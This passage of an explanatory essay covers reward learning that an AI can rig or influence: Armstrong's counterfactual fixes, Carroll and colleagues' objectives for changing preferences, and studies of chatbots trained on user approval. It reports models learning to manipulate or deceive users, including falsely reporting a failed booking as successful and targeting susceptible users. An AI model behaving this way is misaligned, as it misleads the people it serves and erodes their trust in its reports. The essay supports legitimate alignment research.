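The designers' bonus for asking fails because the machine can earn the 7 only by asking someone who approves, and asking reveals that the person doesn't. To outweigh the gain from changing the person's attitude in this example, asking would need to earn more than 4 extra points. Designers would have to know that gain in advance, and a large bonus would encourage the machine to ask questions whose answers it already knew. The machine might also give the drug first and then ask, to collect the bonus.

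In the discussion, Shah asked whether the machine could choose actions by its current estimate of the reward function. Suppose it initially puts the probability that the person disapproves at 90 per cent. By that estimate, giving the drug is worth −0.4 and asking is worth 1.6, so it would ask. Armstrong replied that the estimate depends on the machine's actions. His reply is less convincing for a single decision than for a long series, because the machine has not yet done anything to affect the estimate. But a machine that evaluated everything by its current estimate would assign no value to finding out that the estimate was wrong.

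### Three ways to learn badly

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect from each action in each situation. The machine moves around a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

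A standard machine adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, it gives each career a probability of one half. A "counterfactual" machine treats the correct reward function as whatever the mother would say if the machine walked straight to her. The researchers used that answer as the true reward for both machines and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

| Parents' answers | What the standard machine does | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual machine's score |
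|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard machine can already predict what the mother will say, but the money is worth a full 10 points to it only after it hears her answer. The detour loses it 0.4 points whichever reward function is correct.

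In the second row, the machine avoids asking either parent. It can predict that either would say doctor, and that the stethoscope would then earn it at most 0.7 after a visit to the father. If it doesn't ask, the money counts for half of 10, or 4.9 after the penalty for moving. In the third row, it asks the father only because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it pursues the career that the mother would have rejected and ends up with −0.3.

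These experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it, since anyone could work out the best routes by hand. They also depend on the assumption that the mother's answer is correct. If the father's were correct instead, the standard machine in the third row would be doing very well.

### What the person would have said

The counterfactual machine is an example of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If designers tell a machine to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the machine cannot change the contents. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. They can instead tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained if they had never switched the machine on. The machine can still write a message, but it would learn nothing from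 it about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The same method would work for reward queries. A designer could define the dispatcher's reward function as the answer she would have given to the neutral question. The software could still ask the leading question, but it would have to discount an answer of A by how often that question changes people's answers. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals limit influence in a similar way, by treating every prompt as if it came first.

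Another repair changes the learned reward functions directly, so that their average stays where a default policy would put it. With the neutral question as the default, the software would interpret the leading question as follows:

- Answer A: 0.6 R_A + 0.4 R_B
- Answer B: 1.4 R_B − 0.4 R_A

Their average is 0.5 R_A + 0.5 R_B, so the process is now unriggable. If the action that suits one answer earns nothing under the other, the leading question is worth 5.96 points and the neutral one is worth 7, so the software chooses the neutral one. But after an answer of B, it would lose points for doing things that suit A, although no dispatcher said she disliked them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this method can produce reward functions outside the range of the original ones.

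Both repairs require designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because designers often want people to be able to correct a machine's reward function when it turns out to be wrong.

### A fact that may not exist

A process can be uninfluenceable only if some fact about the person's reward function exists independently of the machine's questions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, such a fact exists by definition, as Shah pointed out in a comment that Armstrong discusses in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Armstrong replied that the machine still needs assumptions to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

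Assuming that a true reward function exists does not remove the incentive to rig unless the learner also interprets the answers correctly. Suppose the dispatcher has a fixed reward function, but the software's updating rule treats every answer as truthful. Its model of people still correctly predicts that 90 per cent will say A, so the software calculates a 90 per cent chance of becoming certain of A. It again calculates that the leading question is worth 9.4, although the question's true average is 5.4.

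It is harder to say what to do if the dispatcher had no view about distant pantries until someone asked. Her answer to the neutral question then reflects how she reacts to that wording. Small changes of wording can shift people's answers, so another question that seems as neutral might have led her to a different view. A designer could still make the process uninfluenceable by choosing one wording as the default, but that choice would then partly decide what she wants.

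### Reward functions that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a fixed reward function. It extends the Markov decision process to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which each action can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state. That state includes anything that affects how the person judges outcomes.

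In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100. It makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at 100, but if the system stops, he returns to his original view. If each exposure counts as Bob rates it at the time, three total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by making him a believer and keeping him one. Under his original reward function the system should never show him conspiracy theories, while under the later one it should always do so. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under all the reward functions a person could come to have.

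They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's reward function whenever this leads to a higher long-run average score. Suppose the delivery software can earn 4 points a day by serving a dispatcher who wants B, or spend three days earning nothing while it persuades her to want A, then earn 10 a day. After five days it has 20 points either way, and from the sixth day persuasion gives the higher total. Planning only a day ahead would remove this incentive, but a short horizon creates others. For example, a recommender system that considers only the next click may offer clickbait that loses the user's trust later.

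Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which reward function should count.

| Objective | Reward function that judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The one they end up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | The one they start with | Can prevent them from changing their minds |
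| Natural shifts | The ones they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, as long as it changes only as it would have without the system | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
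| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Someone must decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every one they could have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD requires a system to do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one for which no other passing policy does better under some of these functions without doing worse under others. Inaction always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does.

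A system that optimizes a person's initial reward function can still influence them, even though using that function seems to remove any reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to write poetry and keep him at it, although he would then rate his life at −10 at every step.

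Carroll and colleagues consider some influence legitimate, since people may use a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot because they want it to change them. The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable, because a different story with the same numbers can make the change in Bob's example look desirable. Designers have to choose between a cautious system that may do very little and a more useful one that depends on a contestable judgement about influence. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people help one another without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes.

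One way to measure influence is to compare the person's reward function with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. By this measure, a neutral question that leads a dispatcher to think about distant pantries for the first time, and so changes her priorities, counts as influence just as a leading question would. A learner that had to avoid all influence could not ask the neutral question.

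In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard asking about a preference as an intervention in how it forms, and consider influence "neither bad nor avoidable". They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. Instead, they want limits on how a system may change a person over time, including limits on conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, and on how far the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened. They also want people's values to develop with accurate information and without manipulation.

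Requiring people to approve in retrospect has the same weakness as the final reward function, since Bob the believer might approve of everything the system did to him. The requirement is useful only with the other limits, and Kanwal and Tran sketch the mathematics but do not decide how strict each limit should be. Their most practical idea for reward queries is to separate a system's actions from how it presents options and asks for input, which they assign to designers and institutions. If the food charity wrote the question, the delivery software could not replace it with a leading one. The software might still gain by choosing when to ask or which dispatcher to ask.

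*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which changes a learner should follow when people's moral judgements shift over repeated sessions. Later answers may be the better guide if people are still working out what they think, but the learner should average out random changes. The paper argues that researchers need to understand why the judgements changed before deciding, since both explanations can fit a change in the answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population in which people also influence one another.

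### Training on approval

Developers have begun to train chatbots on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down, so the chatbot is talking to the person whose approval counts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them when this brought better ratings. For example, when a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

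Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the model also learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. These results show that the incentive is strong enough to affect a real training method, but not how often this would happen in practice, because other language models played the users and the researchers designed the situations so that manipulation could be rewarded.

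Evidence from real users is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs up more often than average. Some people also sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The study was observational, so it doesn't show that training on approval caused this behaviour. The paper notes that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else.

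*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The researchers trained models on the earlier ratings, and the participants then talked to these and other models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on ratings, which were also more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. This confirms, with real people, that training on approval can strengthen behaviour whose long-term effects may be harmful. In a parallel test, simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did but predicted individual judgements poorly, which is another reason not to take rates from Williams and colleagues' simulations literally.

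The conversations with the new models were too short to show whether the models would change what people want. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on user approval or one trained without it, and ask both groups the same questions about their values before they start and again several months later. The researchers would have to write the questions themselves, since a chatbot trained on approval might learn to ask leading ones.
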